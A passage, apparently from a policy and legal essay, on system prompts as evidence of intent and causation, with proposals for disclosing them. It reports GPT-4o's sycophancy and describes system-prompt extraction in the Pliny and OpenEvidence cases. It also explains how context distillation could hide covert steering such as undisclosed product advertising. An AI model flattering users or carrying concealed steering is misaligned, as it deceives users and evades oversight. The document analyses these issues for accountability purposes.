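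The rewriting took effect even where it made no sense, and Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. It also seemed to refuse all requests for pictures of white men. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people about three weeks after the launch. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google's tuning to show a range of people had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He blamed the refusals on a separate fault that had made the model much more cautious than Google intended.

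Google plainly wanted variety when someone asked for a picture of a person walking a dog. It has users all over the world, and image models tend to reproduce stereotypes from their training data. Anyone who found the instruction could fairly infer that purpose, but not that Google wanted historically false images. On that point, Raghavan's statement that "this wasn't what we intended" is easy to believe. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the staff responsible probably hadn't been given the resources to do the work properly in the time available. If so, the fault was closer to carelessness than to intent.

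In a case like this, it should be unusually easy to prove that the instruction caused the behaviour, because the instruction's effect is itself text. If Google kept the rewritten requests, its engineers could see whether "South Asian" had been added to a request for a picture of a German soldier before Imagen 2 generated an image. Outsiders had much less evidence. Raghavan did not quote the instruction, and the press report relied partly on a user who claimed to have got Gemini to describe it.

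### GPT-4o's flattery: a suspicious line that was not the cause

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Outsiders looked for the cause of ChatGPT's sycophancy in its system prompt. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted the prompt before and after OpenAI edited it, and Willison (2025) published a comparison. The older version told ChatGPT to "try to match the user's vibe", which fitted the behaviour. The newer one replaced this with an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", and the behaviour improved after the change. An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, had also seemed to admit that the prompt was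 responsible, writing that the company "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects".

OpenAI later said that the phrase about vibes was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The newsletter Interconnects pointed out that the update had also changed the model's weights. OpenAI attributed the fault mainly to training. The company trains its models partly by scoring sample replies with several reward signals and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no supporting data.

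OpenAI edited the prompt late on Sunday 27 April as a quick, temporary repair. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. An edited prompt can suppress behaviour that the original didn't cause. The edit also added a ban on flattery as well as removing the line about vibes, so even if ChatGPT improved that night, the ban alone could explain it.

The old line may still have contributed. It could have been harmless with the previous weights and made matters worse with the new ones. To find out, OpenAI would have had to run both versions of the model with and without the line and compare all four combinations.

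### Replaying the conversation

An investigator can run the same kind of test on Coach Rex. It has four steps:

1. Obtain the exact model version that produced the reply, its settings, and everything it received that evening, including hidden system messages, stored facts about the member and earlier messages.
2. Replay the conversation up to the member's last message and generate 500 replies.
3. Replace the line about doctors with a neutral line of similar length in the same place, and generate 500 more. Simply deleting the line would also move the others, and Laddha and colleagues' results suggest that position can matter.
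4. Have people mark the harmful replies, using a definition written in advance and without knowing which prompt produced which reply.

Suppose that 18% of the replies are harmful with the line. The share of these that is attributable to the line is

attributable share = (rate with the line − rate without it) / rate with the line

| | Harmful with the line | Harmful without it | Attributable share |
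|---|---|---|---|
| Strong effect | 90 of 500 (18%) | 15 of 500 (3%) | 15/18, or about 83% |
| Weak effect | 90 of 500 (18%) | 80 of 500 (16%) | 2/18, or about 11% |

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate the share of smokers' lung cancers caused by smoking. In cases about toxic substances, some American courts treat a doubled risk as enough to show that the substance more likely than not caused the illness, because the share caused by the substance is then at least half. By that reasoning, the member would succeed on this point in the first row and fail in the second. She would still have to show that she went to the gym because of the reply.

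With 500 replies for each prompt, chance could easily produce a difference of 2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about 4 points in the first row and 5 in the second. The investigator would need about 5,500 replies for each prompt to reliably detect a true difference of 2 points.

Testing a prompt's effect need not be expensive. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an automated system that investigates odd replies by editing the prompt, generating new replies and measuring how often the behaviour recurs. An investigation takes 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about $1 to $2. Reading the transcript is a poor substitute for these experiments. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested whether language models could identify the step that caused an AI agent to fail. The best accuracy was about 14%.

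### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula assumes that the line only adds harmful replies. If the line also prevents some that would have occurred without it, more of the harmful replies seen with the line must be due to it, so 83% is a minimum. The formula also gives an average over many runs, and it applies to the member's own reply only if the replay reproduces everything relevant about her conversation.

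Two lines in a system prompt can each be enough to produce the same reply. If either the line about doctors or "Never let members make excuses" would have made Coach Rex dismiss a member's dizziness, removing only one of them changes nothing, so the investigator should also remove both. California's courts ask whether something was a substantial factor in causing the harm, partly to handle cases where either of two causes would have been enough and each could otherwise be ruled out because of the other.

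Replaying a fixed history can also hide an effect of the wording. Suppose Coach Rex had mocked the member for weeks whenever she mentioned feeling unwell, so that by the evening of the accident she described her symptoms in a single word. The line about doctors might have shaped those earlier replies, but the test uses the same replies in both conditions. The investigator could restart the conversation from the beginning with a simulated member, but would then have to defend the simulation. This problem is much greater for a conversation that lasted months, such as Adam Raine's, than for a single exchange.

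### When the old model is gone

The test depends on access to the right model. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared the same conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first test question, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of strongly liberal users. By July outsiders could no longer query Grok 3, so the paper could show from saved replies that the behaviour had changed, but not why, or whether xAI had intended the change.

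If the model behind Coach Rex is gone, an investigator could test the line on its successor, but the result would be weak evidence about the original because the experiments on conflicting instructions found large differences between models. The evidence would be somewhat stronger if the line had a similar effect on the versions released just before and just after the missing one. If the gym changed the line at some point, the investigator could also compare logged replies from before and after the change. That comparison fails if the developer updated the model at about the same time, as happened with GPT-4o.

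Developers often keep old weights after they withdraw a model from public use, so a court may be able to order access. The gym's member would need that order to cover the developer as well as the gym, because the gym probably never had the weights. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, which avoids the problem.

Outsiders can run some tests without a court order while a model remains available and its prompt is public. *Don't Change My View* (2025) compared Grok 4's replies under xAI's published prompt with its replies under a version rewritten for the study to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest that the paper's method can detect such a change from the replies alone, although the study tried only one altered version of xAI's prompt.

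### Causation without intent, and intent without causation

Suppose the prompt had told Coach Rex to keep dizzy members training until they fainted, and the model's safety training made it ignore the instruction. A replay would show no effect, but the instruction would still be very strong evidence of purpose. It might support a charge of attempt, since an attempted crime doesn't have to succeed. A high attributable share also doesn't make a clumsy instruction like Gemini's malicious.

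Test results are evidence of what a company knew if it had them before the harm. Say the gym ran the replay in January, got the 18% and 3% figures, and expected 200 dizzy members to consult Coach Rex over the next year. It would have expected about 36 harmful replies with the line and 6 without it. Keeping the line after that would be at least reckless if the gym understood that the replies could injure people. If an investigator produced the same figures after the accident, they would not show what the gym had known in January, but they would help a negligence claim by showing what a cheap test would have revealed.

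OpenAI's evidence about its GPT-4o update was less clear-cut. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and users who tried the update in a small test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no evaluation before launch specifically tracked it. OpenAI released the update anyway and later said this was "the wrong call".

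This falls well short of practical certainty that the update would flatter users. OpenAI's model spec also discouraged sycophancy, which is evidence that the company did not want it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". A plaintiff harmed by the update would probably have a better argument for negligence, because OpenAI had recognised the risk and not tested for it. If it turned out that testers had noted the model encouraging people's delusions or recklessness, a claim that OpenAI was reckless would become much more plausible. OpenAI did know about the problem by the night of 27 April, and its position would have been far worse if it had left the update running for another month.

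A company's own tests can also weaken the protection it gets from a well-meaning prompt. If the gym had told Coach Rex to send ill members to a doctor, and its tests had shown that the chatbot did so only 60% of the time, the instruction would still be evidence of good intentions, but the test results would suggest the gym knew it often failed.

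## Rules and proposals for disclosing system prompts

Most companies decide who may read their system prompts, unless a court or regulator intervenes after someone is harmed. Some governments and campaign groups want disclosure to be routine. Existing disclosure arrangements differ in who reads the text, whether the company has a choice and what else it must hand over.

| Arrangement | Who reads the prompt | Does the company have a choice? | What comes with it |
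|---|---|---|---|
| Publication by Anthropic and xAI | Anyone | Yes | Earlier versions |
| US federal purchasing rules | The agency buying the chatbot | Not if the agency makes disclosure a condition of the contract | A usage policy, a summary of the model and a way to report bad replies |
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office and evaluators | Only about whether to sign the Code | A full model spec, within a report on the model |

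None of these arrangements covers drafts and staff comments, which a plaintiff can demand in discovery and which are usually better evidence than the prompt itself of why someone wrote a line. But routine disclosure makes a company commit to a text before it knows which line will matter in a lawsuit.

### What companies publish

Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024. By June 2026 it had posted between one and four versions for each of 13 models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The older versions are useful because the rules change. Neumann and colleagues found that within months Claude's prompt went from permitting some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic sexual or violent material. If Claude wrote a disturbing story for a teenager, an investigator could check, without going to court,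 which rule was in the published prompt that day.

xAI's repository covers more products. It includes the text that xAI adds to requests from outside programmers, while Anthropic's published prompts apply only to its own apps. However, xAI had last updated the repository in December 2025 when the institute finished collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Either xAI had left Grok's prompts alone for about six months, which included the scandal over sexualised images, or it had stopped publishing its changes. I­t edited the prompt several times in a single week of July 2025, so the second explanation seems more likely.

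The institute assessed nine companies, and the other seven published no system prompts for their deployed models. The table covers the five largest American developers in the index.

| Company | System prompts | Detailed model spec | EU Code of Practice | Grade for information sharing | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | Published | Signed | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Secret | Published | Signed | B− | C |
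| Google DeepMind | Secret | None | Signed | B− | C |
| Meta | Secret | Promised | Declined | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Published | None | Signed one chapter | D | F |

xAI's grades show how little a published prompt reveals about the rest of a company's work. In a separate index from December 2025, xAI scored 14 out of 100, one of the lowest scores in that index's history. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* explains that the company shared nothing about its training data, its models' risks or its precautions against them.

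### An American rule about intent

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful and politically neutral. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily find them. A vendor may show compliance by disclosing its system prompt, among other documents.

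System prompts are unusually good evidence under a rule like this. In most of the cases above, the prompt proved that someone wanted a particular line, but not that they wanted the harm. Such a rule forbids putting the judgment into the model, so a line such as "always defend the president's party" could itself be a violation.

Other lines in prompts would be harder to classify. Google plainly intended Gemini to depict a range of people, but Americans disagree about whether that is an ideological judgment. The exception for judgments that users can readily find also gives developers a reason to publish slanted prompts, since they could then argue that users were free to read them. Few people, however, look through a company's code repository before using its chatbot.

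The ban on intentional encoding also doesn't cover unintended bias. *AI Transparency* (Burtell and Mahmood 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, cites a study that gave 24 models 11 political tests. All but one leaned left, and researchers had deliberately trained the exception to lean right. A model can pick up such a lean from its training data without its developer intentionally encoding anything. The order's separate neutrality requirement might still exclude the model, but an agency would need test results to find out, because the system prompt could show no bias.

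### What agencies can ask to see

Russell Vought, who directs the White House's budget office, explained how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum better known as M-26-04. Agencies must always ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased outputs. Agencies that need more assurance, for instance because the public will use the chatbot, may also ask for system prompts.

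In that tier an agency can ask for the model's instructions on how to respond when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. It can also ask what the filters block, what the developer changed to satisfy a foreign government, and what a reseller added through its own prompts, fine-tuning or filters. The reseller's additions matter because agencies often buy models through intermediaries. Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

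The memorandum exempts national security systems, and agencies don't have to apply it to models they get under a free open-source licence. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, but they must amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable" or before extending them.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, calls this a massive loophole, since most leading developers already had federal contracts. Hickok also objects that vendors may evaluate themselves, that users' complaints go to the vendor and not the government, and that the public sees none of the documents. This secrecy limits the rule's value for anyone injured by the same model elsewhere, because an agency might hold a dated copy of the relevant prompt without the plaintiff knowing.

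### What a false prompt could cost a vendor

Vought told agencies to state in their contracts that these requirements are "material to eligibility and payment". The stated purpose is to help an agency cancel a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The wording could also help the government sue under the False Claims Act. Under that law, people who knowingly make false statements to get federal money owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim.

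The statement "this is our complete system prompt" can be true or false, even though the instructions in the prompt can't be. Suppose an agency pays a vendor $50,000 a month for a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. The agency asks for the system prompt, and the vendor sends a copy from which someone has removed the line "Mention that the opposition wants to cut these benefits." Over two years, the vendor sends 24 invoices and collects $1.2 million. If a court decides that the chatbot was worthless to the agency, the vendor owes $3.6 million, three times what it collected. If the court also treats each invoice as a false claim, penalties at 2025 rates of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 per claim would add between about $340,000 and $690,000.

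The government would have to prove that the vendor knew the copy was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It would not have to prove that the vendor meant to deceive anyone. This would be much easier than proving most of the claims in earlier sections, because a server log containing the line missing from the copy would be strong evidence that the copy was false. An employee who knew about the edit could also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money.

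In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that labelling a requirement as material is relevant but not decisive, and that the false statement must have been capable of affecting the decision to pay. If the government pays in full despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. NYU's *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (2025) predicts that courts will struggle with this test, because agencies knowingly accept some uncertainty about how well AI performs. That acceptance is a good defence for a vendor whose chatbot makes mistakes, but a poor one for a vendor that submitted a doctored prompt, because an agency that tolerates errors has not agreed to accept false documents.

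Hickok's organisation and others warned the budget office, with examples, that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, but agencies kept using it. If someone later sued xAI for misrepresenting Grok's neutrality, the company could argue that the government had heard the complaints and paid anyway. xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency over 18 months, so even triple damages might be only $1.26 per agency. The penalties and the loss of future business would matter far more.

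### A stricter contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for other agencies, spent much of 2026 drafting a standard AI clause. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) describes the March version. Under that draft, the government could assess a system and suspend its use until the contractor fixed any problems. A contractor that lost its contract for breaking the neutrality rules could owe the cost of shutting the system down.

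A revised draft followed in June. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause* (2026), the draft bars contractors from intentionally embedding partisan judgments through training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents, system prompts or other settings. A contractor therefore couldn't comply by removing a slanted instruction from the prompt and training the model to behave the same way.

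The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system complied. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that the June draft drops this qualification, so contractors would have to ensure compliance. Some contractors resell models from developers that have no contract with the government and may not know that an agency is a customer, so they would in effect be guaranteeing another company's intentions. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August 2026, the date of the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

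### The European Code of Practice

The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer can use the Code to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, those that could pose "systemic" risks, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report that includes a model spec. Under Measure 7.1 of the Code, the spec has four parts:

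- the principles that the model should follow
- how it should rank different principles and instructions
- the topics on which it should refuse instructions
- the system prompt.

Teams that evaluate the model should also receive the spec, but the public doesn't. By signing, OpenAI and Google agreed to give system prompts to a regulator that they don't show their users.

The European approach has an advantage over the American one because evaluators who have the prompt can test whether the model follows it, whereas an American agency can ask for the text without testing anything. But Neumann and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't require a version history or a new evaluation when the prompt changes. A copy of Grok's prompt from the start of July 2025 would have been out of date within a week. The Code also doesn't cover the instructions that other companies add, so the AI Office might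 have the developer's prompt for the model behind Coach Rex and not know about the gym's line on doctors.

Chan identifies another gap. Developers may have to document how well a model follows its spec where a failure would contribute to a systemic risk, such as large-scale manipulation, but they probably don't have to for other behaviour, even if the spec tells the model to obey the law.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. An American plaintiff may also benefit, by asking in discovery for whatever the developer gave the Commission.

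### Bills in Congress

No general American law requires developers to publish their system prompts. California's and New York's laws on the most advanced models focus on catastrophes. They require developers to report incidents such as a theft of model weights that leads to a death or a loss of control that injures someone, but they would not have required a report on Grok's antisemitic posts.

In March 2026 three members of the House of Representatives, two Democrats and a Republican, introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. It would direct the FTC to set disclosure requirements for the largest models, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). Don Beyer, the lead Democrat, said the public should have some insight into how companies train and test their models, but that companies should not have to give away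 their "secret sauce". The FTC would probably have to decide whether a system prompt is something the public should see or something companies may keep secret.

Supporters of the bill include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the nonprofit Mental Health America. The bill had gained another Republican sponsor by early April. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, said companies might be wary of letting the agency write the rules when critics accuse it of becoming politicised.

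### Public prompts and public specs

The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish both their prompts and their specs, and wants governments to consider requiring this. It argues that editing the prompt is the quickest way for an impulsive executive or a rogue employee to bias a chatbot, and that a public prompt would expose the edit. It also asks for the spec because a patient company could avoid this exposure by training the model to behave as it wished.

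The group worries about manipulation subtler than Grok's remarks on South Africa. Its hypothetical examples are a chatbot that recommends a particular antidepressant to sad users because the manufacturer paid for the mention, and a highly capable AI whose spec requires it to obey the chief executive even when the orders are unethical. The group suggests that any large market could impose the rule, since companies would then have to be transparent everywhere.

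Companies could redact dangerous passages if they explained why. For example, a developer might withhold a list of secret bomb-making techniques after independent experts confirmed that it contained nothing else. This seems workable for a few technical subjects, but companies could abuse it if they were also allowed to redact anything they considered commercially sensitive.

The proposal relies on ordinary corporate law and whistleblower protection to deal with lying. According to the proposal, if a company published one spec and secretly trained its model on another, an employee could report it, and the company would face a charge of "at the very least" securities fraud. That claim is too confident, because securities fraud requires a falsehood that would matter to a reasonable investor, and many lines in a prompt would not. Laws against deceiving consumers fit better, and some don't require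 proof of intent.

Honest mistakes are a bigger problem for the proposal. A company can publish its prompt in good faith without knowing everything its software sends to the model, as Grok's reactivated instructions showed in July 2025.

### Publication as a source of evidence

Burtell and Mahmood also propose compulsory publication, for use in lawsuits as well as for public scrutiny. They want Congress to require the largest developers to publish a "system specification" with their training objectives, intended values, policies on different kinds of content, known limitations and later changes to the model. The list omits system prompts, although the brief describes them as a possible source of hidden bias. Unless lawmakers added them, a developer could describe its policies in general terms and keep the exact instructions secret.

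The proposal would also make developers disclose safety plans, test results and serious incidents. Burtell and Mahmood argue that courts could then compare a defendant's precautions with those of its competitors. They point out that the public only learned how often OpenAI's software had flagged Adam Raine's messages because his parents sued.

Suppose six other fitness chatbots had published specs requiring them to recommend a doctor to anyone who felt dizzy. The injured gym member could use those specs to argue that Coach Rex fell below the normal standard of care, without proving what anyone at the gym was thinking. But if none of the six specs mentioned dizziness, the gym would argue that it had done what everyone else did. This would help its defence but not settle the case, because American courts can find a whole industry careless.

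Some critics oppose disclosure for this reason. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, told Bloomberg Government that the House bill seemed more about creating "further avenues for litigation" than about transparency. The objection has some force if lawyers use stray sentences from a long document to start weak cases, but less if courts can use the published facts to dismiss them sooner.

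Burtell and Mahmood's brief cites a reply by Sam Altman as evidence that executives deliberately bias their models. After critics suggested that Trump's team had used ChatGPT to work out its tariffs in April 2025, the investor Paul Graham proposed to Altman that OpenAI bias the model towards "better policies". Altman answered, "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it". The reply can be read at least as plausibly as a joke, and no edit to a prompt or change in training accompanies it. A published history of ChatGPT's prompts would have let anyone check whether a relevant line had appeared that month.

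### Reports on whether the model obeys

A spec is of little use to outsiders who don't know whether the model follows it, so Chan proposes that developers test each behaviour in the spec and publish the results, or explain why they didn't test it. They would keep measuring after release and collect their significant failures in one place, with an account of what went wrong and what they changed. They would also describe how they make models follow the spec, which could include disclosing the system prompt.

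Existing reports have gaps. Chan notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, covers data destruction but includes no clear test of whether the model pauses for approval when it should.

These reports would help someone prove what a company knew. Suppose that under the gym's spec, Coach Rex should send ill members to a doctor, and in January the gym reports that Coach Rex does so 95% of the time. If 10,000 members a year mention feeling ill, the gym can expect about 500 failures. It could not plausibly claim in June that it didn't know about the problem. The report would also help the gym if the gym had raised the rate from 80% and was still trying to improve it.

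Chan concedes that such numbers are hard to interpret. A score of 98% would mean 200 failures instead of 500, but those 200 might include the most dangerous cases. A low score might reflect a difficult task rather than a lack of effort, and two companies might measure the same behaviour differently. Companies might also stop measuring what they would have to publish. To prevent this, a disclosure rule would have to specify some of the tests.

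### Security and trade secrets

Companies most often object that attackers could study a published prompt to find ways around its guardrails. Some people in the industry gave this warning when Anthropic began publishing its prompts, but ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reported that the decision had not significantly increased the threat. Attackers can often extract a usable version of a prompt anyway, so secrecy may do more to keep it from ordinary users than from attackers. The objection is stronger for some other material, such as a list of the signals a company monitors, which could help an attacker avoid detection.

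Businesses also argue that a good prompt takes work and that competitors would copy it. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in federal court in Massachusetts, claiming that the chatbot's system prompt was a trade secret. It alleged that a Pathway executive had posed as a medical professional to get access to the chatbot and had then tried to make it reveal the prompt.

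Under federal law, a trade secret must have economic value because others don't know it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. Competitors may lawfully work out a secret by studying a product, but may not obtain it by misrepresentation. *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical* therefore raises the question whether coaxing a chatbot into reciting its instructions is closer to studying a product or to misrepresentation. The alleged use of a false identity gave OpenEvidence a stronger position than it would have against a curious customer.

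A rule requiring companies to publish their system prompts would put some of them at a disadvantage, because their prompts would no longer be secret. The harm is probably small for a general chatbot, since Anthropic has published its prompts for two years and remains one of the leading developers. It could be larger for a specialist service whose main contribution is a carefully tested prompt on top of someone else's model. Confidential disclosure to a regulator, as in Europe, mostly avoids the problem. Even documents used to train a model can sometimes be extracted from it. In 2025 an outsider got a model in the Claude 4.5 family to reproduce a text of about 14,000 tokens on its character and values, and Anthropic confirmed that the text was authentic and had been used in training.

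An American law requiring disclosure would also face a free speech challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court found those parts likely unconstitutional because they forced companies to express views on controversial subjects. A law that made developers explain their political and moral judgments could face the same objection. A requirement to publish the existing prompt, without commentary, might be easier to defend.

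### Prompts written for an audience

Disclosure could make system prompts weaker evidence of what developers intended, because people write differently when they expect strangers to read the result. Chan warns that companies under pressure to demonstrate adherence to their specs might make them vaguer or leave out behaviours that are hard to achieve. Companies might change their prompts in the same ways.

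In the earlier calculation, finding a line about dizziness in a secret prompt raised the probability that the company knew of the danger from 20% to 71%. If every prompt were public, most of the companies that knew would remove such a line. Suppose the share of those companies with the line fell from 30% to 4%, while the share among the other companies stayed at 3%. The likelihood ratio would drop from 10 to about 1.3, and finding the line would raise the probability from 20% to only 25%.

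However, the gym's members could still benefit if it removes a dangerous line from its system prompt because the line is embarrassing, provided that it doesn't produce the same behaviour by other means. Disclosure might therefore prevent some injuries while making it harder to prove intent in those that still happen.

Neumann and colleagues make a more basic criticism of the rules in both the United States and Europe. They argue that officials treat the prompt as a guide to intent and behaviour, although it is not a reliable guide to either. M-26-04 mentions system prompts under training, customer controls and third-party changes, but not under evaluation. An agency could therefore certify that a vendor meant its chatbot to be neutral without finding out whether it is. Neumann and colleagues call the result a "false sense of control".

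They recommend that regulators pair any disclosed text with tests of the full set of instructions, and require companies to record and justify each change. They also advise against standard wording, because a sentence that works on one model may fail on another. Testing would cost more than collecting documents, but it would produce evidence about performance, which an agency buying a chatbot needs more than evidence about intentions. The dated justifications for each change might be most useful to a court deciding whether a company acted knowingly.

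### What users want to know

In their 2026 survey of 109 people, Neumann and colleagues found that 89% wanted some transparency about system prompts. Only 27% wanted to see full prompts, and 23% preferred summaries. Participants wanted the information mainly to help them trust the system and understand its abilities and limits.

They accepted that disclosure has risks: 73% considered security a valid concern, 57% misuse and 40% political exploitation of the prompts. Most also wanted some influence over the instructions, but only 8% wanted to edit them without restriction.

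The sample was small and unusually familiar with AI. About 44% used it at least daily, and only 12% had not known that system prompts existed. Asking for more information also takes a participant no effort, and many people who say they want it would probably never read a 16,000-word prompt. A summary is more practical for them but less useful to an investigator, since a company could describe the gym's line about doctors as "keeps conversations focused on fitness".

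Participants most often wanted to see the information at first use (60%), and 55% wanted it when the system changed. Neither the American memorandum nor the European Code gives users such a notice. If Coach Rex had announced in March that it would no longer suggest seeing a doctor unless asked, some members would have ignored the message, but others might have complained in time for the old line to be restored.

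## Would disclosure move steering into training?

If the gym had to show members every change to Coach Rex's prompt, it might train the model to follow embarrassing instructions instead of putting them in the prompt. Suppose the gym sells its own snack, the RexBar, and its secret prompt contains the line "When members ask what to eat, recommend RexBars, and don't mention that we make them." A new law then requires companies to publish their prompts. The gym could delete the line and fine-tune the model to recommend RexBars anyway. The published prompt would be complete and accurate but wouldn't reveal the advertising.

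This is displacement, the move of steering from a disclosed place to an undisclosed one. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, warn that a company could write prompts that satisfy a regulator while using fine-tuning to get different behaviour. The argument that disclosure rules would cause this rests on four claims:

1. Some companies want to hide some of their steering.
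2. Training can do what a prompt does.
3. Training costs little enough to be worth the trouble.
4. Training leaves less evidence.

### Who would want to hide an instruction?

Companies have little reason to hide most of a system prompt, such as tool descriptions and formatting rules. They have more reason to hide an instruction that stops working once users know about it. xAI's line protecting Musk and Trump was one example, since a list of people who spread misinformation is of little use to a reader who knows the chatbot has to leave out two names. The RexBar line is similar, because members would discount the advice if they knew it was an advertisement.

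The best-known cases of secret political steering all happened at xAI and involved prompts. This fits AI Futures Project's view that only a patient company would use training instead. But these cases are a biased sample, because a clumsy line in a prompt is much easier to catch than careful training.

A company could also easily publish a false prompt. AI Futures Project thinks few would, because regulators, investors, journalists and customers punish lies more harshly than silence. If that is right, companies are more likely to move their steering into training, where they can hide it without lying about their prompts.

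### How training can replace a prompt

The standard method is context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a prompt were present. For the RexBar line, it would work roughly like this:

1. The gym collects several thousand typical messages from members.
2. It sends each message to a copy of the model that has the line in its prompt. This copy is the teacher.
3. It sends the same message to a second copy without the line, the student.
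4. It adjusts the student's weights to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's.

After enough rounds, the student recommends RexBars without any instruction to do so.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced the method at Anthropic. Their training minimises

*L*(θ) = *D*<sub>KL</sub>( *p*₀(*X* | *C*) ‖ *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*X*) )

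Here *p*₀(*X* | *C*) is the probability that the original model (the teacher) gives to a text *X* when it has the prompt *C*, and *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*X*) is the probability from the model in training (the student), which has weights θ and no prompt. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. For the next token, it is the sum, over all possible tokens, of the teacher's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's.

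Suppose the teacher begins its recommendation with "RexBar" 80% of the time and the student does so 30% of the time. If we group all other answers together, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. When the student reaches 75%, the divergence falls to about 0.007.

Training the model on the words of the prompt itself teaches it to produce text like the prompt instead of acting on it. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of numbers. A model given the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list does not predict that a new text will begin with 64.

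The researchers' own prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all. The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many, but not all, of their tests. Workers who compared the two preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time. The researchers distilled the prompt to save computing power and leave more room for the conversation, not to conceal it.

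Others soon applied the method to instructions like those in commercial prompts. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) mentions work from 2022 that distilled short persona instructions, and *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) trained a model to directly give the answers it would otherwise have reached by reasoning step by step.

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) changed the procedure so that the student writes its own replies and the teacher, which has the prompt, evaluates them token by token. The student therefore learns to correct its own mistakes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two small models.

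| Model and task | No prompt | With the prompt | Prompt distilled into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical questions | 68.4 | 72.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical questions | 59.4 | 66.4 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, spotting harmful text | 70.7 | 75.3 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, spotting harmful text | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.1 |

Each run took only 50 training steps, with 128 examples per step. The distilled models probably beat the prompted ones because their training also included questions like those in the test, so the table doesn't prove that training makes a model more obedient than a prompt does.

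Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on that point in *Open Character Training*. They gave three small open-weight models 11 personas, such as sarcastic, loving or malicious, either by system prompt or by training, and then told the models to stop role-playing. The prompted models often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant, while the trained ones mostly stayed in character. Training barely affected scores on standard ability tests, except for the malicious persona, so such tests would be unlikely to reveal most personas.

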